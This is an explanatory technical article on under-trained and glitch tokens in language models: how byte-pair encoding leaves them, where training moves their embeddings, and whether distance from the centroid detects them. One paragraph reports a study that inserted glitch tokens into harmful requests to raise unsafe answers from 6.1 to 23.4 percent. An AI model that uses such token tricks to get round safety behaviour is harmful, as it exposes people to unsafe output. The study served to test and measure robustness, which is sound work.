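# Low-dimensional projections of token embeddings and the detection of under-trained tokens

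## What are token embeddings, and what is an under-trained token?

A large language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts any text into pieces from a fixed list. Each piece, called a token, is a word, part of a word, a single byte, or a control symbol such as the one that marks the end of a document. The list is the model's vocabulary, which in current models has from about 32,000 to more than 260,000 entries. For each entry, the model stores a vector, a row of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text.

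A token that appears millions of times in a model's training data ends up with a vector that reflects how people use it. An under-trained token is in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in that data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a survey of two dozen models with public weights, Land and Bartolo (2024) reserve the word "untrained" for tokens that clearly never appeared.

Many tokens in a vocabulary go unused because an automated procedure, rather than a person, picks most of the entries.

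### Byte-pair encoding and its leftovers

Nearly all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to text. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. It stops after a set number of merges, so the vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

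Suppose the whole text consists of the word "hat" five times and the word "cat" twice. The starting symbols are a, c, h and t. The pair a-t occurs seven times, h-a five times and c-a twice, so the first merge creates "at". Now h is next to "at" five times and c is next to "at" twice. The second merge creates "hat" and the third creates "cat". The vocabulary now contains four letters and three merged tokens, for a total of seven entries.

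If the tokenizer now processes the same text, it turns every word into a single token, either "hat" or "cat", and never produces "at". BPE created "at" as a step towards the longer tokens and keeps it in the vocabulary. This does little harm in ordinary English, because "at" is a word and appears inside other words, but a fragment of a rarer string may have no other use. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, entry 42,089 is " TheNitrome" (the leading space is part of the token) and entry 42,090 is " TheNitromeFan", a username. BPE numbers its tokens in the order it merges them, so it made one of these merges directly after the other. Almost every " TheNitrome" in the tokenizer's training text must therefore have been followed by "Fan", which left the shorter token with almost no uses once the longer one existed.

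Bostrom and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, blamed such problems on BPE's greedy algorithm, which makes the best merge available at each step and never revisits it. They preferred unigram tokenization, which starts with a large vocabulary and trims it, and found that its tokens matched the real parts of words more closely. Most developers still use BPE.

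BPE's second weakness is that it counts occurrences regardless of where they come from, so a string repeated often enough in one file can become a token. The vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for programming code, contains a very long token made of the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with "ipsum" misspelt as "ipum". Land and Bartolo searched the published data behind that tokenizer and traced several such tokens to a single document illustrating how long a Java variable name can be. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) reconstructed the merges that led to one of these tokens. The parts merged to form it are all in the vocabulary too, and many of them also look under-trained. Because of the typo, they would be of no use even for another project with the same filler text.

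Chizhov and colleagues also trained a BPE tokenizer on code and counted how many repositories contained each merge. Tokens such as "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR", all from one PHP project, appeared within the first 5,000 merges, so under-trained tokens are not confined to the end of the merge list. Other under-trained tokens, such as "perty", "verride" and "urrent", came from a great many repositories. These are leftovers like "at", because "property", "override" and "current" had absorbed nearly every occurrence of them.

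### Vectors in, scores out

When a token appears in the input, the model looks up its input embedding, which is a row in a table, and passes it to the later layers. These layers transform the vectors for all positions in the text. The vector at the last position, after a final normalisation, is called the final state. The model also has a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, with one for each token. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of the final state and each output embedding by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The sum is the token's logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

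The two tables have the same shape, so a model can use one table for both, in which case its embeddings are called "tied". *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended tying after finding that it improved predictions. Tying also saves memory, especially in small models. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), the embedding tables hold over 73 percent of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a small research model, but about 9 percent in the version with 2.8 billion parameters. Large models therefore gain less from tying, and many no longer use it. GPT-2 ties its embeddings. Of more recent models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. In an untied model, each token has two positions in two different spaces, so a claim about a token's "embedding"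 is unclear unless it specifies the table.

A toy case shows the measures that researchers apply to these vectors. Let the three merged tokens from above have output embeddings in two dimensions, with invented values: "hat" at (3, 4), "cat" at (8, 6) and "at" at (1, −1). The centroid is the mean of all the vectors, each token counting once however common it is. Here it is (12/3, 9/3), or (4, 3). The norm of a vector is its length, its distance from the origin. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance ignores length and compares directions only:

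cosine distance between a and b = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

| Token | Vector | Norm | Euclidean distance from centroid | Cosine distance from centroid | Logit when the final state is (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.04 | 5 |
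| cat | (8, 6) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| at | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 5 | 0.86 | −3 |

Each measure picks out a different token. The token "at" has the shortest vector, "hat" has the vector nearest the centroid, and "cat" has the vector that points in exactly the centroid's direction. Anyone looking for tokens "in the middle" of the cloud first has to decide what that means.

In the last column, the logit for "hat" is (−1 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 5. The softmax turns the three logits into probabilities of about 73, 27 and 0.02 percent. With a final state of (1, 2), the logits would be 11, 20 and −1, and "cat" would have the highest probability, partly because its vector is long. A real model does the same calculation in far more dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 dimensions for each of its 50,257 tokens, so its embedding table holds 38.6 million numbers.

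### Two bodies of text

Developers usually build the tokenizer on a comparatively small sample of text, then train the model on a much larger body of text. If the sample resembles the training text, most tokens get used. A string that is common in the sample but rare in the training text becomes an under-trained token.

The mismatch is worst when developers borrow a tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2, later models from other organisations, reused GPT-2's vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo found considerably more under-trained tokens in them than in GPT-2. One of these was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which their tests did not confirm as under-trained in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX allows a cleaner comparison because its developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same collection of text. Its 20-billion-parameter model had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo v1.7, which reused the tokenizer with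 other data, had 178. The two models differ in more than their data, but the gap is large and in the expected direction.

Processing errors can also produce under-trained tokens. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese-English model, includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because line breaks written as "\n" in the tokenizer's data lost their backslashes.

Two other kinds of token overlap with under-trained tokens but are not the same. One is the unreachable token, which the tokenizer never produces from text. To find these, Land and Bartolo turned each token back into a string, tokenized the string and checked whether the same token came out. In Cohere's Command R model, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens failed this check, and their vectors showed no sign of training either. OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, but many of them seem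 to have occurred in training, so a token can be unreachable today and still have a well-trained vector. A breaking change in the tokenizer software explains part of this discrepancy.

A partial UTF-8 token holds a piece of a character. UTF-8 is the standard way to store text as bytes, and it uses three bytes for a typical Chinese character. If BPE starts from bytes, it can merge the first two and leave them in the vocabulary as a token that doesn't correspond to any character. Some of these tokens are leftovers, as " TheNitrome" is, while others are regularly used as parts of rare characters. The eleven byte values from 0xF5 to 0xFF never appear in valid UTF-8, so their tokens are among the few that an outsider can assume are untrained without seeing the training data. Placeholders are another such group. GPT-J's makers added 143 dummy tokens only to round the vocabulary up to 50,400.

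### The discovery in 2023

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across under-trained tokens by accident in January 2023, while at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They were working on a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. Their method relied on tokens with related meanings lying close together, so they tested this with k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into a given number of groups around group means. Most clusters made sense. To see what each one was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre.

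Rumbelow and Watkins expected to find typical members of the clusters, but many runs returned the same handful of strings: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint", and some control characters. Most of these tokens did not belong to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the strings had the smallest norms, which was wrong. They then guessed that the strings lay close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which was true in some models but not in another.

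Web searches for the strings explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It could not repeat the strings, and returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". They then tested an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, with twelve variants of a request to repeat a string. The answers included claims not to have heard, insults, wrong spellings and, for " guiActiveUn", "You are a banana." Some prompts produced different answers on different tries even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its top-scoring token.

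To find out how many such tokens there were, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They used pattern matching to remove those that came back more or less intact, which left a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50 and removed the ones it reproduced, which left 374. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" because ChatGPT stalled on them or made something up, or the GPT-3 model answered with something insulting, sinister or bizarre. They called the other 241 "merely confused". For instance, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". These are also BPE leftovers, pieces that almost never occur outside the longer word. The published list of weird tokens later grew to 141.

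The counts deserve some caution. Rumbelow and Watkins called their working definition fuzzy, and a token that either model happened to repeat correctly was not counted. OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT throughout, and had apparently patched the behaviour by the middle of February. The tokens' positions came from GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the strangest answers came from models whose embeddings were not public, such as GPT-3. The models shared a vocabulary but may not have placed its tokens in similar positions.

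Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a partial explanation, that the tokenizer was built from different text than the models were trained on. The strings looked as if they had been scraped from online shops, game logs and Reddit, sources that OpenAI may well have left out of the models' training text. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reported a later example that fits this explanation, in which GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The likely source of the string is a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum whose members count upwards together. Willison credits the prompt engineer Riley Goodside with the phrase "glitch tokens" for such cases.

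### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is one that makes a model behave abnormally, for example by failing to repeat it. The term describes behaviour, while "under-trained" describes the token's history in the training data. Under-representation in the training text often causes glitch tokens, but some glitch tokens are not under-trained, and some under-trained tokens do not cause abnormal behaviour. Much of the literature conflates the two categories. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), for example, treats under-representation as the cause of glitch tokens in general.

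AI21's Jamba model has a token that marks the start of a text. The token's vector shows clear signs of training, but in Land and Bartolo's tests the model never gave it a probability above roughly one in a hundred million when asked to produce it. The token occurs only in inputs, so the model never learned to output it. It therefore badly fails a behavioural test for under-trained tokens, even though it is not under-trained.

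The opposite case appears in gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 family of models with public weights. Its vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one behind GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens with very short vectors, nearly all of them reserved symbols or bytes that valid text cannot contain. These tokens are very probably untrained, but they hardly ever cause trouble because almost nobody can type them. The related model GPT-5 instead fails on tokens like the Abkhaz word for "population". When asked to repeat that word, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similarity in meaning suggests, but does not prove, that the token occurred somewhere in training.

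Behavioural counts also depend on how hard the test is and how able the model is. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models and labelled a token a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, 29,451 of 248,320 tokens failed at least one task, and 16,884, or 6.8 percent of the vocabulary, failed plain repetition. The problem therefore persists three years after the first reports, but neither figure should be read as a count of under-trained tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B use the same tokenizer, yet the smaller model failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger on 15,878. Unless Meta trained the two models on very different text, rarity cannot explain the difference of about six thousand tokens, and the larger model is better at the tasks.

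### Why anyone looks for them

Under-trained tokens are a problem partly because they waste space in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has a fixed size, so each one takes the place of a token that would have shortened some text and reduced the computation needed to process it. Land and Bartolo estimate that severely under-trained tokens make up roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary in most models, so this loss is modest.

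Unexpected behaviour is more serious, particularly now that models read web pages, databases and code that no one has checked. The strings that cause it can look ordinary. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which one model took for a game about building forts. The same model answered correctly when there was a space after "fort". They also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them. The share fell to 6.1 percent when they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters. The text was identical in both runs, so the difference must come from the tokens, although another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges only 93 percent of the time.

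A model's developer can find under-trained tokens by counting how often each token appears in the training data. Few others can, because companies rarely publish the data or the counts. Outsiders can study the model's behaviour, which depends on much besides token rarity, and, if the weights are public, the token embeddings.

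## Where does training move the vector of a token it almost never sees?

Training works by gradient descent. The model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and a loss function combines these predictions into a single number, which is higher when they are worse. The gradient gives, for each number in the model, how fast the loss would change as that number increases. An optimiser, the program that updates the model, then moves each number slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate.

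If a token never occurs in the text, its vector in the input embedding table has no effect on the loss, because the model never looks it up. Its vector in the output table still affects every prediction, because the softmax uses the scores of all tokens.

### The push on an output embedding

Let h be the final state, e_i the output embedding of token i, p_i the token's probability, and t the token that really comes next. The logit of token i is then e_i · h. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token:

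loss = −log p_t = −(e_t · h) + log Σ_j exp(e_j · h)

To get the gradient for e_i, differentiate both terms. The second term contributes p_i × h for every token, because the derivative of the logarithm is exp(e_i · h) divided by the whole sum, which is the softmax probability, times h. The first term contributes −h, but only for the correct token. Therefore:

gradient for e_i = (p_i − 1) × h if token i is correct

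gradient for e_i = p_i × h if it is not

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the same formula and credit it to a 2021 paper by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards the final state. Every other token's vector moves away from that state, in proportion to the probability the model gave the token.

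In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, the final state (−1, 2) gave "hat", "cat" and "at" probabilities of about 73, 27 and 0.02 percent. If "hat" is correct and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step moves the vector for "hat" by (−0.027, 0.054) and the vector for "cat" by (0.027, −0.054). The vector for "at" also moves away from the final state, but only by (0.00002, −0.00005), about a thousandth as far as the vector for "cat".

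Suppose that "at" is never the correct token. Its vector after training is then

e_i (end) = e_i (start) − learning rate × Σ p_i × h

where the sum runs over every prediction in training. No term in this sum ever pulls the vector back. If the final states pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel out, so a lasting drift requires the final states to have something in common. In many models they do, because the final normalisation adds the same learned vector to each of them. The pushes then add up in the direction opposite to this common part.

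Tokens that are never correct all drift the same way, because they are scored against the same final states and, early in training, have nearly equal probabilities of about one divided by the vocabulary size. If one scores higher than another, training pushes it harder, which reduces the difference. In directions that the final states rarely take, each vector keeps its random initial values. The vectors should therefore form a fuzzy cluster on the opposite side of the origin from the average final state. Land and Bartolo make the same prediction, and add that the shared direction lets the model reliably assign very low logits to these tokens.

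Each time a rare token is correct, its vector moves towards the final state with almost full strength, because 1 − p_i is close to 1. These pulls roughly balance the pushes away from final states when the token's average predicted probability matches its real frequency, so a token that is correct once in a million predictions settles where the model gives it about one chance in a million on average. A token that is never correct receives only pushes, so it never reaches this balance.

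Under plain gradient descent, though, the push weakens as the token's probability falls. If the final state stays steady, the logit falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. Once the decline is under way, each further drop of 2.3, which divides the probability by ten, takes ten times as many steps in total. Some models, such as GPT-J and Phi-2, also add a learned bias to each token's logit, and training can lower this bias without moving the vector.

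### Input embeddings that nothing moves

In an untied model, the input embedding of a token absent from the training data has a gradient of exactly zero, because changing it would not alter any prediction made during training. It therefore keeps its random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them.

The starting values of an embedding vector usually come from a normal distribution. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses a standard deviation of one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, which gives every vector a length close to 1. With 1,024 dimensions, the lengths typically vary by about 2 percent, and any two vectors are almost at right angles. Untrained input embeddings therefore start in a thin shell around the origin and, unlike untrained output embeddings, acquire no common direction.

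Weight decay multiplies numbers in the model by a factor slightly below one at every step, which keeps them from growing too large. In the most common version, the factor is 1 − (learning rate × decay). After n steps at a constant learning rate, an absent token's vector has shrunk to this fraction of its starting length:

(1 − learning rate × decay)^n ≈ exp(−learning rate × decay × n)

With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99998, so after 200,000 steps it keeps 1.8 percent of its length. But developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, it averages 55 percent of the peak, and the vector keeps 11 percent of its length.

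The table applies this second calculation to training runs from Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, whose decay setting was 0.1.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Steps | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.0006 | 203,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.0002 | 50,000 | 58% |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.0002 | 200,000 | 11% |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.00016 | 401,000 | 3% |

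The same decay setting can leave an absent token's vector at more than half its starting length or almost at the origin. The last column is also hypothetical, because Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk applied decay only to the linear layers and exempted the embeddings. With that recipe, an absent token's vector in an untied model would keep its full starting length. Stollenwerk and colleagues tested a version of decay that does not depend on the learning rate. Its factor of 0.9999 per step would leave 0.005 percent of the starting length after their 100,000 steps. Decay shrinks a vector without changing its direction, so cosine distances between absent tokens stay the same.

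Without weight decay, absent tokens stand out by length only if training makes the other vectors longer, which can happen slowly. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* plots vector lengths in an untied OLMo model with about a billion parameters. After 10,000 steps and 20 billion tokens, the input embeddings still had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial lengths. At 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity between an input embedding and its starting vector was 0.87, compared with 0.56 for output embeddings. Even many common tokens' input embeddings were still close to their starting vectors.

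A token that appears once or twice is also hard to tell apart from one that never appears. Nearly all developers train with the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each number in the model, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. The update is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. With Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's settings, a single appearance late in training causes a series of shrinking updates totalling about 5.8 times the learning rate for each number in the vector, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 1,024 dimensions, that is roughly 6 percent of the typical starting value Stollenwerk and colleagues use.

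### One table for both jobs

In a tied model, each token's vector gets gradients from its use as an input and as an output. A token absent from the training data gets no input gradient, so the output gradient alone determines where its vector moves. If the token later appears in a prompt, the model's input for it is a vector that training has adjusted only to keep the token's score low.

For ordinary tokens, both the input and output sides move the vector, but the output side has more influence. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* measured both gradients while training a tied OLMo model and found that the output side supplied about 70 percent of the total during the first 1,000 steps. The paper also compared finished tied and untied models, after fitting a linear map between their tables. The tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output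 table and 0.53 with the untied input table. The two models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia also found the tied table closer to the untied output table.

To test whether the gradients cause the resemblance, the same researchers multiplied the input gradients by five during training. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input table was 0.222, compared with 0.216 without the scaling, and similarity to the output table was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one run per setting. If the output and input gradients originally had shares of 70 and 30 percent, the scaling should have given the input side the larger share, yet the table still resembled an output table more. The size of the gradients may therefore matter less than how often they update each vector.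 Output gradients act on every vector at every step, while input gradients act only on tokens in the current batch, so the difference is greatest for rare tokens.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, gave much the same account in a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's 2023 post. He pointed out that GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the vectors of the weird tokens come from the output side, where a constant gradient pushes their logits down. He called a vector shaped only to produce a large negative logit an unnatural input to a model, and expected this to be the cause of the strange results. He also thought the clustering results were an artefact of tying and would not carry over to GPT-3, which he believed to be untied.

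Nanda pointed out that even in a tied model, the effective output vectors are not exact copies of the input vectors, because the final normalisation multiplies each dimension by a learned weight before the scores are computed. When he plotted the lengths of each token's two vectors against each other, they matched fairly well for most tokens but differed widely for rare ones.

His account fits the derivation, but tying cannot fully explain why tokens lie near the centroid, because Rumbelow and Watkins also found the weird strings there in GPT-J, which has untied embeddings. In an untied input table, the vectors of tokens absent from training can end up near the centroid because they stay short and the centroid is not far from the origin.

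### The drift of the whole vocabulary

The push on wrong tokens acts on the entire vocabulary, since every token is wrong most of the time. Research on its wider effects began with Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They observed that most embeddings in tied models end up in a narrow cone, especially when the models are trained on large datasets, and they regarded this as a serious limit on what the vectors can represent. They proposed countering it with an extra loss term, cosine regularisation. A year later, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions even with this term.

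The vectors appear to lie in a cone mostly because they are measured from the origin. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, the 2021 paper by Biś and colleagues showed that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centroid, which has moved away from the origin. Even an evenly filled ball of radius 1, if its centre is 5 units from the origin, fits inside a cone that opens about 12 degrees to either side. Biś and colleagues attributed the move to what they called the common enemy effect, in which the vectors of all the wrong tokens move away from the same final state at each prediction.

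Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk objected that this explanation is incomplete. The pushes on the wrong tokens are proportional to their probabilities, which add up to 1 − p_t. The correct token is pulled the other way with a strength of exactly 1 − p_t. The gradients therefore sum to zero:

Σ_i (gradient for e_i) = (Σ_i p_i − 1) × h = 0

Plain gradient descent may move every vector, but it leaves the centroid where it started. In the toy example, the steps for "cat" and "at" together exactly cancel the step for "hat".

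Adam upsets this balance because it gives each vector its own effective learning rate. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's average squared gradient is roughly proportional to its frequency. The most frequent token in their training text makes up about 3.7 percent of all tokens, so a token that appears once in ten million has an average squared gradient about 370,000 times smaller. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, so a gradient of the same size would move the rare token's vector about 600 times as far. The pushes on rare tokens therefore outweigh the pulls on common ones. The centroid moves with the rare tokens because it counts each token once and most of the vocabulary is rare.

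For a token that is never correct, Adam also removes most of the slowdown described above. Each of the token's gradients is its probability times a final state, and Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels the probability. The vector keeps moving at a nearly constant pace until its gradients shrink to about the size of the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, which is 0.00000001 in these experiments.

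To test their explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed the optimiser for the embeddings alone. Coupled Adam replaces each token's average squared gradient with the mean over the whole vocabulary, so that all tokens have the same effective learning rate. In a tied model with 125 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens, this reduced the distance from the origin to the centroid from 82 percent of the average vector length to 3 percent. Plain gradient descent with momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, reduced it to 2 percent. Each figure is an average over three runs.

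That is strong evidence for small models. In their largest model, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, removing the individual scaling reduced the figure from 41 to 14 percent, so about a third of the shift remained. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the remainder, since their derivation covers only the output gradients, but they did not test this.

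Changing the optimiser also reversed the correlation between vector length and token frequency, which in the small model was −0.66 with standard Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam. A few extremely common tokens can dominate a correlation with raw frequency, so the negative figure does not mean that the rarest tokens have the longest vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* includes a plot of the tied OLMo model in which length increases with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreases for the most common tokens. A short vector is therefore an uncertain sign of rarity in a tied or output table, whereas in an untied input table there is a direct reason for rare tokens to have short vectors.

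### Moving the centroid back

Stollenwerk and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2026 and subtracted the centroid from every output embedding after each training step. For a given hidden state h, adding the same vector c to every output embedding adds c · h to every logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradients do not change. The location of the origin therefore does not affect the model's predictions, and an output vector near the origin is unusual only if the other vectors are not near it.

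They centred the vectors because large logits cause rounding errors that can make a training run fail. They trained models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates, with and without tying. Subtracting the centroid, or adding a loss term that penalises its distance from the origin, prevented most of these failures. Weight decay pulls every vector towards the origin, but it helped only a little, and at high learning rates the centroid still moved far from the origin.

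Centring moves all output vectors by the same amount, so it preserves every distance between them, including the gap between a cluster of never-correct tokens and the rest. It therefore does not repair under-trained tokens, but it puts the centroid at the origin, so a search for such tokens can treat "near the origin" and "near the centroid" as the same thing. Fern (2026) announced another regularisation technique that May in the post *A little over 2 years ago, I solved the SolidGoldMagikarp stability problem*, which gives no method or measurement to compare with these results.

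### What to expect in each table

Whether the cluster in an output table is also near the centroid depends on three lengths. Let a be the distance that the pushes have carried the cluster from the centroid, s the length that remains of each token's random starting vector, and r the distance of a typical well-trained token from the centroid. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to a given line, so Pythagoras' theorem puts an under-trained token at a distance of about √(a² + s²). It is closer to the centroid than a typical token if

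a² + s² < r²

With invented values of s = 1 and r = 3, a cluster 2 units away passes this test because its tokens are 2.2 units from the centroid. A cluster 4 units away fails because its tokens are 4.1 units from the centroid. Under-trained tokens have no learned meanings to move them in different directions, which tends to keep the distance small. The continual pushes tend to increase it, though Adam makes the centroid follow part of the way. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger in a given model.

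Weight decay shrinks s because it erases the starting values, while the pushes are renewed at every step. It should therefore tighten the cluster without bringing it to the origin. The prediction for absent tokens is the same in a tied table as in an untied output table, and *GPT2 is unigram-ist* found that GPT-2's rarest tokens do clump together. A start-of-text marker is an exception in untied models, because its input embedding is well trained while its output embedding gets only pushes.

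The table gives the predictions for tokens that never appear in the training text, in models trained with Adam and without centring.

| Embedding table | Weight decay | Near the origin? | Near the centroid? | In a separate cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input | No | Only relative to trained vectors that have grown longer | Only if the centroid is near the origin and trained vectors have grown longer | No shared direction; a shell at the starting length |
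| Untied input | Yes | Yes, if the decay is strong or training is long | Yes, if the centroid is also near the origin | Yes, a clump around the origin |
| Untied output | No | No | Only if a² + s² < r² | Yes, with a shared direction but fuzzy |
| Untied output | Yes | No, because the pushes continue | Only if a² + s² < r² | Yes, and tighter |
| Tied | No | No | Only if a² + s² < r² | Yes, with a shared direction but fuzzy |
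| Tied | Yes | No, because the pushes continue | Only if a² + s² < r² | Yes, and tighter |

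## Are under-trained tokens the ones nearest the centroid?

Rumbelow and Watkins checked their guess about the centroid in GPT2-small, GPT2-xl (the largest GPT-2) and GPT-J, which share a vocabulary. For each model, they ranked the 50,257 tokens by Euclidean distance from the centroid, then compared the distances of the 133 "truly weird" tokens with those of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Embeddings | Mean distance from centroid | Where the weird tokens tend to be | " petertodd" |
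|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | Tied | 3.39 | Near the centroid | About average |
| GPT2-xl | Tied | 1.84 | As far from it as tokens get | About average |
| GPT-J | Untied | 1.00 | Near the centroid | 74th nearest |

The reversal in GPT2-xl shows that no simple rule links under-training to distance from the centroid. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 models on the same web pages with the same tokenizer, so a token that is rare for one is rare for the other. Something other than rarity must determine whether a token ends up closer to the centroid than average. The previous section gave a condition for this, a² + s² < r², where a is how far training pushes never-correct tokens from the centroid. In GPT2-xl, a seems to have grown too large, but Rumbelow and Watkins could not check this because they had no copies of the model from earlier in training. They suggested that the models may also have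 started from different random values.

These are tendencies even within one model. Weird tokens appeared at all distances, and some very common tokens, such as "advertisement", were about as close to the centroid as the weird ones. The token " gmaxwell", which, like " petertodd", seems to come from the name of a Bitcoin developer, was 3.26 from the centroid in GPT2-small, where distances run from 1.54 to 4.83. Its distance is close to the median, yet GPT-3 could not handle the token properly. Because the list of 133 tokens came from the behaviour of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the comparison doesn't directly measure how many under-trained tokens a distance ranking would find.

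### Why nearly every token is at the same distance

The mean distances in the table describe almost the whole vocabulary, because in a space with many dimensions most points in a cloud are about equally far from its centre. To see why, write a token's vector x as the centroid m plus some noise z:

x = m + z

Suppose that z consists of d independent random numbers, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The squared distance from the centroid is the sum of d squares,

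‖x − m‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each square averages σ², so the sum averages dσ² and the distance is about σ√d. For the norm, expand the square:

‖x‖² = ‖m‖² + 2(m · z) + ‖z‖²

The middle term is as often positive as negative and averages zero. The typical norm is therefore

‖x‖ ≈ √(‖m‖² + dσ²)

With few dimensions, a token can easily land near the centroid because several of its coordinates happen to be small, but with thousands of dimensions the small and large coordinates even out. If the noise is normally distributed in d dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance from the centroid is about 1/√(2d) of the mean distance, which is 41 percent in three dimensions and 1.1 percent in the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) describes the same effect in absolute terms, with the mean distance growing like √d while the standard deviation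 stays nearly constant.

The formula also explains why a distance of 3.39 in GPT2-small cannot be compared directly with a distance of 1.00 in GPT-J. Dividing each distance by √d gives a σ of about 0.12 for GPT2-small and 0.016 for GPT-J. This scale depends on the starting values and training, and it affects every token in the model. A token's distance is therefore informative only relative to the distances of other tokens in the same embedding table.

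### Two shells, or one cloud

Watkins returned to GPT-J later in 2023 in *Mapping the semantic void*. He reported that nearly all token vectors have a norm close to 2, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, although he had expected it to be in the middle of that shell. Measured from the centroid, the tokens form a second thin shell with a radius of about 1. Watkins concluded that the tokens occupy the region where the two shells intersect, and illustrated this in three dimensions as a ring.

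Several readers objected that the ring was misleading. One of them generated a single normally distributed cloud in 1,000 dimensions, centred away from the origin, and found both a large shell around the origin and a smaller one around the cloud's own centre. The derivation above gives the same result. It does not depend on the origin, so the cloud lies in a thin shell of radius about √(‖m − q‖² + dσ²) around any fixed point q. Watkins agreed that the shells were a general feature of such clouds and had nothing to do with where training had put the tokens, and he added a note to the post.

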